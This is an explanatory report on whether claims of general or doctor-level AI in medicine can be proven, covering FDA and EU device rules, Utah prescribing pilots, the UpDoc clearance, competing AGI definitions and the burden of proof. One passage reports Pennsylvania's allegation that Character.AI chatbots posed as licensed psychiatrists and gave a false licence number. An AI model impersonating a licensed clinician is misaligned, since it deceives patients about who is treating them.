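# Claims of general AI capability in medicine and other high-stakes fields: proof, supervision and the burden of proof

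## What an AGI-like claim in medicine asserts and who regulates it

American medicine has used artificial intelligence since the mid-1990s, mostly as software that does one narrow job, such as marking a suspicious spot on a scan. Since 2025, some companies have described their systems far more broadly, as doctors or as forerunners of a machine that outperforms every doctor. Regulators, hospitals and patients have to decide what evidence would justify believing these claims.

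Microsoft made one such claim in June 2025. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) reported that an experimental system had solved up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, and wrote that AI could surpass any individual physician across many aspects of clinical reasoning. In the same post, they wrote that the system was not yet approved for clinical use, that AI would complement doctors, and that evidence from real clinics was still needed.

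Luis Wenus, founder of the start-up Nolla Health, went further in October 2026. He called his product the "first ever end-to-end AI doctor" as Utah let it begin issuing first-time prescriptions, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*. The app examines a scan of the user's face and prescribes skin treatments for acne, and physicians approve every prescription in the pilot's opening stage. In a statement in Digital Trends' *A US state just approved an AI doctor*, the company described the pilot as a complement to physicians. Each company made both a large claim and a modest one about its product, and proving the modest claim would not prove the large one.

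Statements like these are AGI-like claims because they credit a system with broad, human-level or better competence in a field, whether or not they use the term AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of AGI or a test for it.

### Four claims in one phrase

The phrase "AI doctor" can carry four different assertions, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

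The narrowest claim is competence on a task, meaning that the system does a defined job as well as trained people do. A fair comparison with clinicians on cases the system has not seen before can establish this. Microsoft's result is evidence of this kind for diagnosing hard written cases.

Generality across tasks means that competence carries over from rare diseases to common ones, from adults to children, and from diagnosis to treatment and follow-up. A high score in one area cannot establish this, so tests have to sample the whole range the maker claims. King and Nori conceded that they still had to test their system on everyday complaints, which fill most of a family doctor's day. Nolla's system has a far smaller range, since it is not allowed to prescribe even oral acne medicines.

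A claim that a system is safe without supervision means that it is safe when no clinician checks its output before it reaches the patient. Average accuracy matters less here than the number of serious errors and whether the system hands over the cases it cannot manage. A claim that the system can replace a clinician includes all of this and more, because clinicians also examine people, notice what a patient has left out, win the trust of families and answer for the result. Evidence for this claim would have to compare patients' health over time with and without a clinician in charge.

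A hypothetical program reads a patient's answers about a headache and names the cause. Its maker tests it on 1,000 patients, ten of whom have bleeding in the brain. The program names the right cause in 960 cases, and a panel of physicians does so in 930. But the program's 40 errors include six of the ten bleeds, which it labels migraine. The physicians make 70 errors, but most are mix-ups between migraine and tension headache, and only one is a missed bleed. The program is competent at naming causes but unsafe without supervision, because on its own it would send six people home with a bleeding brain. A physician who read each case before the advice went out would probably catch most of those bleeds.

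AI has made major advances in mathematics, including proofs of long-open problems, and in software, where it now carries out very large projects. These advances make it more plausible that a system can master a demanding clinical task, but they do not settle whether one has, because both fields have quick and fairly complete checks that medicine lacks. A computer can verify a proof line by line, and programmers can test a program and discard it if it fails. In medicine, the patient's story is incomplete, the outcome may take months to appear, and a wrong answer can harm the patient before anyone notices the error.

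The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* describes an experiment in *Nature Medicine* in which some 1,200 volunteers played patients from written scenarios and talked to chatbots. The conversations arrived at the right condition only 34% of the time, although AI systems had already passed medical licensing exams. The chatbots were older models, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but the experiment's method is still the right way to test a claim about talking to patients.

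### Intended use, and control before and after sale

In the United States, how a product is regulated depends largely on its intended use, meaning what its maker says it is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, applies its device rules to any software that meets the legal definition of a device. How strictly it applies them depends on risk, which it judges from the intended use and the technology. The same AI model can therefore fall outside device regulation as part of a general chatbot but be subject to it once a company sells the model to adjust insulin doses.

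Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, wants the agency to hold to that principle. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that gives clinicians information without overriding their judgment. The FDA narrowed the exemption in 2022 because it was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer, and about emergencies that leave clinicians no time to reconsider. Gottlieb (2025), in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, objects that software could now count as a device merely for combining many kinds of data well, and that makers of medical record systems would then leave out their most useful functions to avoid review. He would allow such tools on the market if they meet FDA criteria for design and validation, and check their value in use.

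That complaint about incentives is fair, but it does not answer the FDA's concern. The exemption assumes that clinicians judge independently, and busy clinicians will check the software's answers less often as it improves. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency's final guidance of January 2026 keeps the distinction between exempt decision support and regulated devices. When the FDA assesses software, it still considers whether a professional can evaluate the output independently.

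Intended use is hard to define for generative AI, which produces text, images or speech. A chatbot accepts almost any question, and one conversation can move from general information to telling a patient what to do. The FDA has acknowledged that such features make a product's intended use harder to confine, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Many of these products also rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products can be built on. Often another company owns that model, and the device maker does not control it.

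Regulators set premarket controls, which cover what a maker must show before it may sell a product or use it on patients, and postmarket controls, which cover everything afterwards. Most AI devices enter the American market through a 510(k), which the FDA describes as a submission demonstrating that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts the share at about 97%. A novel device of low or moderate risk with no equivalent on the market takes a route called De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which typically requires clinical evidence for the device itself. After sale, makers must report injuries and malfunctions, maintain a quality system and seek FDA review before any change that could significantly affect safety, unless the agency has already cleared a plan for that change.

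### Who decides

The FDA decides whether an American company may sell a device and for what use, while the states decide who may practise medicine. Utah ordinarily requires a licence to practise, but its Office of AI Policy can let a company work outside the normal rules for a limited time, as the office's director told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Utah can waive only its own rules, so federal device law still applies, and the office stresses that accepting a company into its programme does not mean it endorses the product.

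FDA clearance does not license an AI to practise medicine. Lawyers at McGuireWoods list the practice of medicine as a separate concern for companies that deploy clinical AI. States have begun to enforce their own rules on practising medicine. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character.AI for practising medicine without authorisation. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the state alleges that the company's bots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number. The Spokesman-Review reported in mid-2026 that neither the FDA nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practise medicine.

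In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis, treatment or another medical purpose. The maker of any device above the lowest-risk class hires a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, to assess it. The Union has no central agency that clears devices as the FDA does. After the assessment, the maker can apply the CE mark and sell the device throughout the Union, under the supervision of national authorities. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls above the lowest class, and its class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The AI Act of 2024, as enacted, adds duties on risk management, data and human oversight for AI devices that need a notified body. Member states decide who may work as a doctor, and a CE mark does not affect that decision.

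The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices in the United Kingdom and has run the AI Airlock, a supervised test programme for AI devices, since 2024. Independent approved bodies assess higher-risk devices for the market in Great Britain, while Northern Ireland follows EU device rules. The General Medical Council registers and licenses human doctors, and the Care Quality Commission registers organisations that provide care in England. A company that offered an "AI doctor" to patients in England could therefore face one regulator for its software, another for its service and a third for any physician it named as responsible.

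### What the FDA has authorised, and the UpDoc puzzle

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, by IntuitionLabs' count, and the agency warns that the list is incomplete. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) reports that Golshani and Joseph examined 1,430 records up to December 2025 and found that the radiology panel had reviewed 76.5% of them and a psychiatry panel none. Golshani, a radiologist, attributes radiology's large share partly to its ready supply of digital images, and does not take it as a sign that software will soon do a radiologist's job.

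Public sources seem to conflict on whether any of these devices uses generative AI. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used it in a regulated way, and a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, confirmed that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. Yet UpDoc (2026), whose chief executive is quoted in the same article, had announced FDA clearance in June for what the company called the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

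The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, which includes a language model, on 23 December 2025 (K253281) as a drug dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. The software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rule, and by default it cannot change the dose by more than 20%. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and directs the patient to medical help.

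According to Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm sets the dose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires later modifications under the product's change plan to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always yield the same dose. The document does not contain the terms "artificial intelligence" or "language model".

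In August 2026 the FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is integral to the device's output or functionality (The National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). If the output that counts is the insulin dose, UpDoc falls outside the definition. It can then be true both that the FDA has cleared a product containing a language model and that it has authorised no device it classes as generative. This is an inference, since the department's published remarks did not mention UpDoc. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, left open the possibility that UpDoc meant a second, newer clearance, but Steptoe ties the announcement to the December clearance.

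The classification is debatable. Innolitics' analysts observe that when the dosing is fixed, the main danger from the language model is that it will extract the wrong facts. If the model recorded a glucose reading of 115 as 150, it would put a wrong number into a sound formula, so a strict reader could call the extraction function integral. The FDA's list helps little, because the agency has so far said only that it will explore ways to tag devices that contain language models.

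The clearance supports a much weaker claim than the "physician-grade agentic AI" of UpDoc's publicity. The FDA accepted the product's competence at one bounded task, within limits that a clinician sets. The company submitted tests of software, cybersecurity and usability, and reported in its summary that it did no clinical testing for the application. The idea has some clinical evidence behind it, since Innolitics traces the product's origins to a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice assistant for insulin, published in 2023.

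### Pilots and federal promotion

More ambitious generative products are at earlier stages. In 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read. The designation eases development and review but does not authorise sale. A separate FDA pilot, TEMPO, lets companies collect data from real use without the usual premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone using an AI voice. In Utah, Doctronic is testing AI that renews prescriptions, and Nolla is piloting AI for first-time prescriptions.

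The US health department is pushing for AI agents that diagnose patients and prescribe treatment, according to Jewett in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns*. The Spokesman-Review reports plans for more than $50 million in research awards for conversational AI in heart care. It also quotes Mehmet Oz, head of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public insurance programmes, on talks about bringing AI agents to "every beneficiary" by the end of 2026. Clinical AI has become a top strategic priority for CMS, according to Landi (2026) in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions*. The agency has set up an Office of Health Technology and Products to lead the work, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026).

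Supporters point to the care that people don't get now. Martin Varsavsky, who founded the AI doctor company Certuma after waiting weeks for a dermatologist, points out that half of American counties have no practising cardiologist. For a patient in such a county, the alternative to an AI system may be no specialist at all, and demanding perfect evidence leaves some illness untreated. Jewett reports that some officials inside the health department worry that the pace is too fast for the thin evidence of safety and effectiveness, and that Silicon Valley investors have too much influence. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, values the Utah pilots for the data they will yield, but expects that people will trust AI too much in some cases and that patients will probably die as a result. The shortage of doctors is a good reason to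 run trials quickly, but it isn't evidence that a particular system is safe.

In August 2026 the FDA published a nonbinding discussion paper on generative AI devices. In it, the agency considers grading risk by a system's autonomy and the harm its errors could do, testing devices somewhat as medical schools and boards test physicians, and accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, and the director of the FDA's digital health centre has said that formal guidance will follow.

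## How general capability is defined and who certifies it

The FDA's idea of examining AI devices somewhat as boards examine physicians depends on agreement about what the devices should be able to do. The medical profession has established this for doctors through curricula and board examinations. AI researchers have no agreed definition of general intelligence, so a system can meet one published definition of AGI and fail another. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has slipped since it appeared only in technical papers.

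### One system, several verdicts

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) sorts existing definitions of AGI into six families according to what each counts as an achievement. Aguilera Briones tests against all six the claim that generative AI systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones composed the claim from arguments common between 2023 and 2025 and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

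| Family | What counts as general intelligence | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Matching or beating people on most cognitive tasks | Can pass, if others accept the claimant's choice of tasks |
| Economic substitution | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI has replaced workers on a large scale |
| Capability levels | Reaching a stated level of skill over a stated breadth of tasks | Not yet: the systems stood on the first rung, "Emerging" |
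| Psychometric profile | Matching a well-educated adult in all ten areas of a model of human cognition | Fails |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience | Fails |
| Refusal of the term | Nothing, since no single threshold is possible or desirable | No verdict |

Popular discussion mostly defines general capability by task performance, and this definition has a good practical defence. If a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid tasks, further tests of its generality can seem pedantic. But the claimant chooses the tasks, and may choose them after seeing the results.

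OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This kind of definition concerns something the public cares about. But employers also replace people to save money. A clinic might replace a triage nurse with a chatbot that does the job worse but more cheaply, and licensing law might keep out a system that does it better.

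Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed capability levels that grade how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it covers. They consider its autonomy separately from both. They describe what a good test would look like but don't provide one, so somebody still has to choose the benchmarks.

The psychometric definition comes from 33 authors who in 2025 adapted the tests psychologists use to map human abilities. AI systems did well in areas that reward knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories. They therefore meet the standard of a "well-educated adult" when the claimant chooses the tasks, but fail it when the whole profile counts. Tests built for people may not measure the same abilities in machines, but the uneven profile is still a warning for medicine. Examiners can pass a young doctor on a sample of topics because human abilities tend to correlate, whereas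 an AI system may do superbly on the sampled topics and poorly on others.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns tasks it has not prepared for. In the 2025 contest, the best entry solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. In 2026, the organisation behind the puzzles tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a newer, interactive version. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The two versions are not comparable, but the paper's verdict of "fails" should not be applied to current systems. Critics of such tests object that the puzzles may measure skill at puzzles rather than general intelligence.

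Those who reject the term AGI argue that people disagree about it because they value different abilities, which more data will not change. Their position provides no test for general capability, but it fits much of medical regulation, since the FDA could clear UpDoc's insulin software without deciding whether any language model is generally intelligent.

A defender of the strong claim can reply that the demanding definitions set the wrong standard. If a system did most of a doctor's work well, few patients would mind that it was bad at abstract puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, one that people with a stake in the result should make openly.

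An obvious weakness of the paper is that one author chose the definitions, devised the five criteria for judging them (whether a definition yields a test, requires breadth, states the role of autonomy, names a standard of comparison and stays stable over time) and assigned every score. Nobody has yet checked whether other people would score the definitions the same way, as the paper acknowledges. A second scorer might well change some scores, but the disagreement between the families doesn't depend on those scores because it is already visible in the results of each family's own tests.

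### A definition relative to tasks, patients and resources

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) expresses this dependence on definitions mathematically. It replaces "A is AGI" with AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), which means that A is AGI given T, μ, Π and B.

- A is the agent, the system under test.
- T is the family of tasks it may face. Each task pairs an environment, such as a patient with symptoms and a medical record, with a rule for scoring what happens.
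- μ (mu) is the probability distribution over those tasks, in other words how often each kind of case turns up.
- Π (pi) is the performance measure, which gives the agent's score on a task.
- B is the resource budget, which limits computing power, memory, practice attempts, time and the use of outside tools.

The agent must satisfy nine conditions to count as AGI. The simplest is breadth:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

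Here τ (tau) is a task drawn at random from μ, θ (theta) is the passing score and δ (delta) is the largest share of tasks the agent may fail. If δ is 0.05, the agent must pass at least 95% of the tasks. The remaining conditions concern adapting to a task, transferring experience, combining skills, withstanding disturbances, pursuing goals, using tools, judging its own confidence and obeying constraints.

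Suppose a diagnostic system handles 98% of adult cases correctly but only 60% of children's cases. In a clinic where 5% of the patients are children, its success rate is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60%, or 96.1%, which meets the breadth condition. In a hospital where half the patients are children, the rate falls to 79% and the same software fails the condition. Majumdar proves that changing μ alone can make a true statement of AGI false. A claim that leaves out μ is therefore incomplete, and no evidence can confirm or refute it. The budget can matter as much. GPT-6 Astra received two different scores on the same benchmark because only one set-up preserved its reasoning.

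Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile because "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy it, but the proof supports a weaker claim. It replaces a share of the ordinary tasks larger than the tolerance, δ, with a task that the agent fails. If δ is 5%, more than one case in twenty must change before the theorem guarantees a failure. A system with little margin can fail after a smaller change. In the clinic above, a rise from 5% to 8% in the share of children would push the success rate just below 95%.

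### What undecidability means for one product

Majumdar proves that no single program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent's description is that of an AGI. The proof rests on Rice's theorem of 1953, which applies to properties that depend on what a program does rather than on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can sort all of them correctly.

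The reasoning behind Rice's theorem starts by supposing that someone has a perfect AGI certifier and wants to know whether some program P ever stops running. They could build an agent that first runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like a known AGI. The certifier would approve this agent only if P stops, so it could be used to tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. This task is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it. In Majumdar's framework, an AI system therefore can't rely on a universal internal check to establish that it, or a successor it has designed, is AGI.

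Rice's theorem fits Majumdar's definition imperfectly, because the theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while every agent in the definition has a budget. If the budget caps the running time and the list of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run the agent on every task and determine whether it meets the definition.

Even if the theorem holds in full, it rules out only a universal certifier, whereas a regulator has to judge one fixed product. The regulator can test the product on cases drawn at random from the intended patients and accept a small, known risk of being wrong. If 300 such cases produce no serious error, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%, because a product with a 1% rate would make no serious errors in 300 cases only about 5% of the time.

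Another of Majumdar's results is that no finite set of observations can settle whether an agent is AGI under every possible distribution of tasks. This holds only if the evaluator places no restriction on the distributions, and a statement of intended use restricts them. The result therefore counts against certifying an AI doctor for any patient anywhere, but not against certifying a dose calculator for adults with type 2 diabetes.

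For regulators, the mathematics implies a limit on what a certificate covers. Approval for one population is no evidence about another, and updating the model creates a new A, for which the old results may no longer hold.

### Who writes, certifies and revises the definition

Who chooses the definition matters if that choice can decide the verdict. Aguilera Briones proposes an audit that records who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain from the verdict, who declares the threshold met, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may change the rule. A financial stake does not count as proof of error in this audit, because someone with a stake may still write a good definition. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) is more suspicious, arguing in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the vagueness of AGI helps companies attract investment because nobody can currently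 check their promises.

OpenAI and Microsoft provide the best-documented case, because their contracts gave the term "AGI" financial consequences for almost seven years. They became partners in July 2019, in a deal that Fortune (2019) described as focused on AGI. OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The 2019 contract became public as a trial exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defines AGI almost in the words of OpenAI's charter, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports. OpenAI's own board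 would decide whether AGI had been achieved, according to eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025), so OpenAI could free itself from its obligations by declaring AGI.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems were capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the work-based definition. Profit is easier to verify than intelligence, but it does not measure intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, while a generally intelligent system that its makers gave away would never qualify.

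The companies changed the arrangement again in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 regardless of verification, and would now include models built after AGI.

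The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer certify itself. But the companies published no criteria for it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out. Two panels could have reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence if one preferred a task-performance definition and the other a psychometric one. The companies also named no members, so outsiders could not check for financial ties or missing expertise. The announcement described no right of appeal. Only OpenAI could start the process, so the panel could block a premature declaration but could not force an overdue one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

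In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the deal. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also describes it as an apparent reference to the clause. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

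Brockman closed the launch of GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He added that he personally thought "we're there", though Bauschard (2026) notes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI made no official declaration. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society found that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, comes fairly close to the definition of AGI in the company's charter, but Tech Trenches found no GDPval result in the launch materials.

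OpenAI's president used the word most freely once no payment depended on it. A cynical explanation is that money was no longer at stake, and a more generous one is that Astra was far stronger than the models of 2025. The public record does not show which is right. The answer makes little difference to a hospital, because no one has certified anything in either case.

A body that certified broad claims about medical AI would need three things the panel lacked: criteria that hospitals could read to know what a product had passed, named assessors with declared interests, and a way for both rejected companies and worried patient groups to contest the result. State licensing boards already license physicians under public rules of this kind.

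### Rewriting "our system is a general AI doctor"

No regulator can test the sentence "our system is a general AI doctor", because it specifies none of the terms in Majumdar's formula. A hypothetical company selling an assistant for telehealth (remote care) could replace it with the following claim.

| Element | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Take a history by text message, then choose between self-care advice, one of five listed antibiotics and a same-day examination |
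| Patients | Adults aged 18 to 64 with a sore throat, a cough or pain on urinating, excluding pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems |
| Setting | A telehealth service whose patients can all reach a clinic the same day, using one fixed version of the software with access to pharmacy records and ten minutes per conversation |
| Comparator | Family physicians at the same service, who treat similar patients through the same text channel |
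| Error limits | Misses at most 2% of the patients who need a same-day examination, and no larger a share than the physicians miss |
| Supervision | A physician approves every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy; self-care advice goes out at once, and a physician reviews a tenth of it within a day |

Most of the rows correspond to Majumdar's symbols. The tasks are T, and the patients and setting together fix μ. The comparator and the error limits set the passing score on Π, while the fixed version, the records and the ten minutes specify A and B. Supervision has no symbol, but the claim needs it because a physician who corrects the software's mistakes changes what patients receive. A physician can catch a badly chosen antibiotic before the patient takes it, but nobody checks self-care advice before it reaches the patient. The danger therefore lies in mistaken self-care advice, so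 the company has set its error limit on missed examinations.

Someone can now disprove this claim, and can work out how much evidence it would take to support it. If one patient in 50 needs a same-day examination, a trial with 10,000 patients will include about 200 who do. If the software misses two of them, its observed miss rate is 1%, well below the 2% limit. But software with a true miss rate of 3% would miss two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the company should also state whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the highest rate that is plausible given the data.

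A list like this can cover everything a foundation model is meant to do. Developers can fairly object to approval one complaint at a time, which could take decades and would ignore what is new about their systems, the ability to discuss almost any complaint. The company could instead write "every adult who contacts the service, for any reason" in the patients row and widen the tasks to match. Testers would then draw cases at random from everything that comes in and add more rare emergencies, which a random sample would mostly miss. The trial would be much larger, and the software's weakest areas would count in the result.

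## Who must prove the claim, and to what standard

The telehealth company's rewritten claim is testable, but a trial with 10,000 patients is expensive. If nobody runs one, the company can correctly say that no one has shown its assistant to be dangerous, and a regulator can reply, also correctly, that no one has shown it to be safe. The burden of proof decides which of them prevails, because the side that bears it must supply the evidence or lose the argument.

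People who argue about medical AI often confuse the duty to prove a claim with the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be before a regulator accepts the claim. A rule for medical products also has to set out what happens while the evidence is missing and patients are asking for the product.

American law places the burden of proof differently for medicines and dietary supplements. The maker of a new medicine must prove that it is safe and effective, and cannot sell it until the FDA agrees. The maker of a supplement can usually sell it without such proof, and the government must prove that it is unsafe before forcing it off the market. Under the supplement rule, a company could sell an "AI doctor" without first showing that it works, and leave others to discover its errors.

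### American device law

Device law puts the burden of proof on manufacturers and importers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires each to ensure that adequate, valid scientific evidence exists and to supply it to the FDA, so that the agency has reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended uses. The rule dates from 1978, and eCFR's *Medical Device Classification Procedures* (2026) still listed its section in July 2026.

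"Reasonable assurance" of safety requires evidence that a device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks and that it poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Reasonable assurance of effectiveness requires evidence that the device will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for. In *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019), the FDA stresses that the law requires reasonable, not absolute, assurance.

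The FDA accepts several kinds of evidence, from well-controlled trials to well-documented case histories by qualified experts. Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not count in a device's favour, but the agency may use them to identify a device whose safety is doubtful.

How much a maker has to prove depends on what it claims. According to FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), reviewers ask whether a device will have the effect it "purports or is represented to have" under the conditions in its labelling. A company that wants its software to diagnose any adult with any complaint has to support that use, which takes more evidence than choosing among five antibiotics. The agency also disregards purely theoretical benefits, so a general argument that AI will transform access to care does not count in a product's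 favour.

Most AI devices do not have to meet the full standard of proof, because they go through the 510(k) process, which requires the maker to show only substantial equivalence to an older device. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* notes that this does not usually take clinical data. A system that claims a doctor's breadth has no older equivalent, so it would need premarket approval or the De Novo route. For De Novo, the FDA expects the maker to understand the device well enough to explain all its risks and benefits, which is hard for software that will answer almost any question.

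Missing evidence counts against the maker of a medical device. According to the Federal Register's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), a device goes into class III and needs premarket approval if there is too little information to place it in a lower class and it supports life, matters substantially to preventing ill health or may pose an unreasonable risk. The maker can study the device before approval but not sell it. Harrison.ai, which makes AI for radiology, petitioned the FDA to loosen its rules. Arnold & Porter report that the agency refused in spring 2026 and reaffirmed that premarket review is essential for such devices.

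The FDA varies the standard of proof, but the maker must still provide the evidence. The agency accepts more uncertainty when patients have no acceptable alternative, when labelling or other safeguards can limit the harm, or when the maker can realistically collect the missing data after sale. Makers of certain devices for very small groups of patients do not have to demonstrate effectiveness, though they must still show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk.

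### Conformity assessment in Europe

The European Union also puts the burden of proof on the maker. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker must use technical documentation and clinical evidence to show that its device meets the safety and performance requirements. The maker also proposes the standard of proof, because it must specify and justify how much clinical evidence is enough for its device. The notified body can reject that proposal, which keeps the device off the market.

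The standard may soon become easier to meet. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to count data from published studies that have not been peer-reviewed, and to accept more evidence from computer modelling and laboratory tests, according to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*. A maker could also claim equivalence to a competitor's device without a contract for access to the competitor's technical file. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, published by caleaeuropeana.ro, reports that the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026 and insists that patient safety standards must not fall. The change on peer review could matter a good deal for AI, since developers often publish results that have not been peer-reviewed.

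The AI Act places additional duties on high-risk systems. Most AI medical devices are automatically high-risk because they need assessment by a notified body, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The date for the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes recruitment, is now 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that these dates are fixed regardless of whether the technical standards are ready.

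A system already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to its category must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls this a loophole that encourages companies to release their riskiest systems early. The loophole is narrower for medical devices than for hiring software, because a diagnostic system released in 2027 must still satisfy the device rules and would avoid only the AI Act's additional requirements.

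Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the delay, but argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus mostly bought time. The Omnibus does let the Commission switch off particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, and the Parliament's health committee wants to remove the duplication. Until that happens, makers have to prepare for both sets of rules.

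### Why the developer should carry the burden

Only the developer has the records of how it trained the system, which versions failed and what users complained about. An outside tester can usually see only the system's answers. If a regulator had to prove danger, it would depend on information from a company that had a reason not to collect it. A company that never looked for missed emergencies would have none to report, and its product would stay on sale. Under the present rule, a company without that information cannot sell its product, so it has a reason to collect it.

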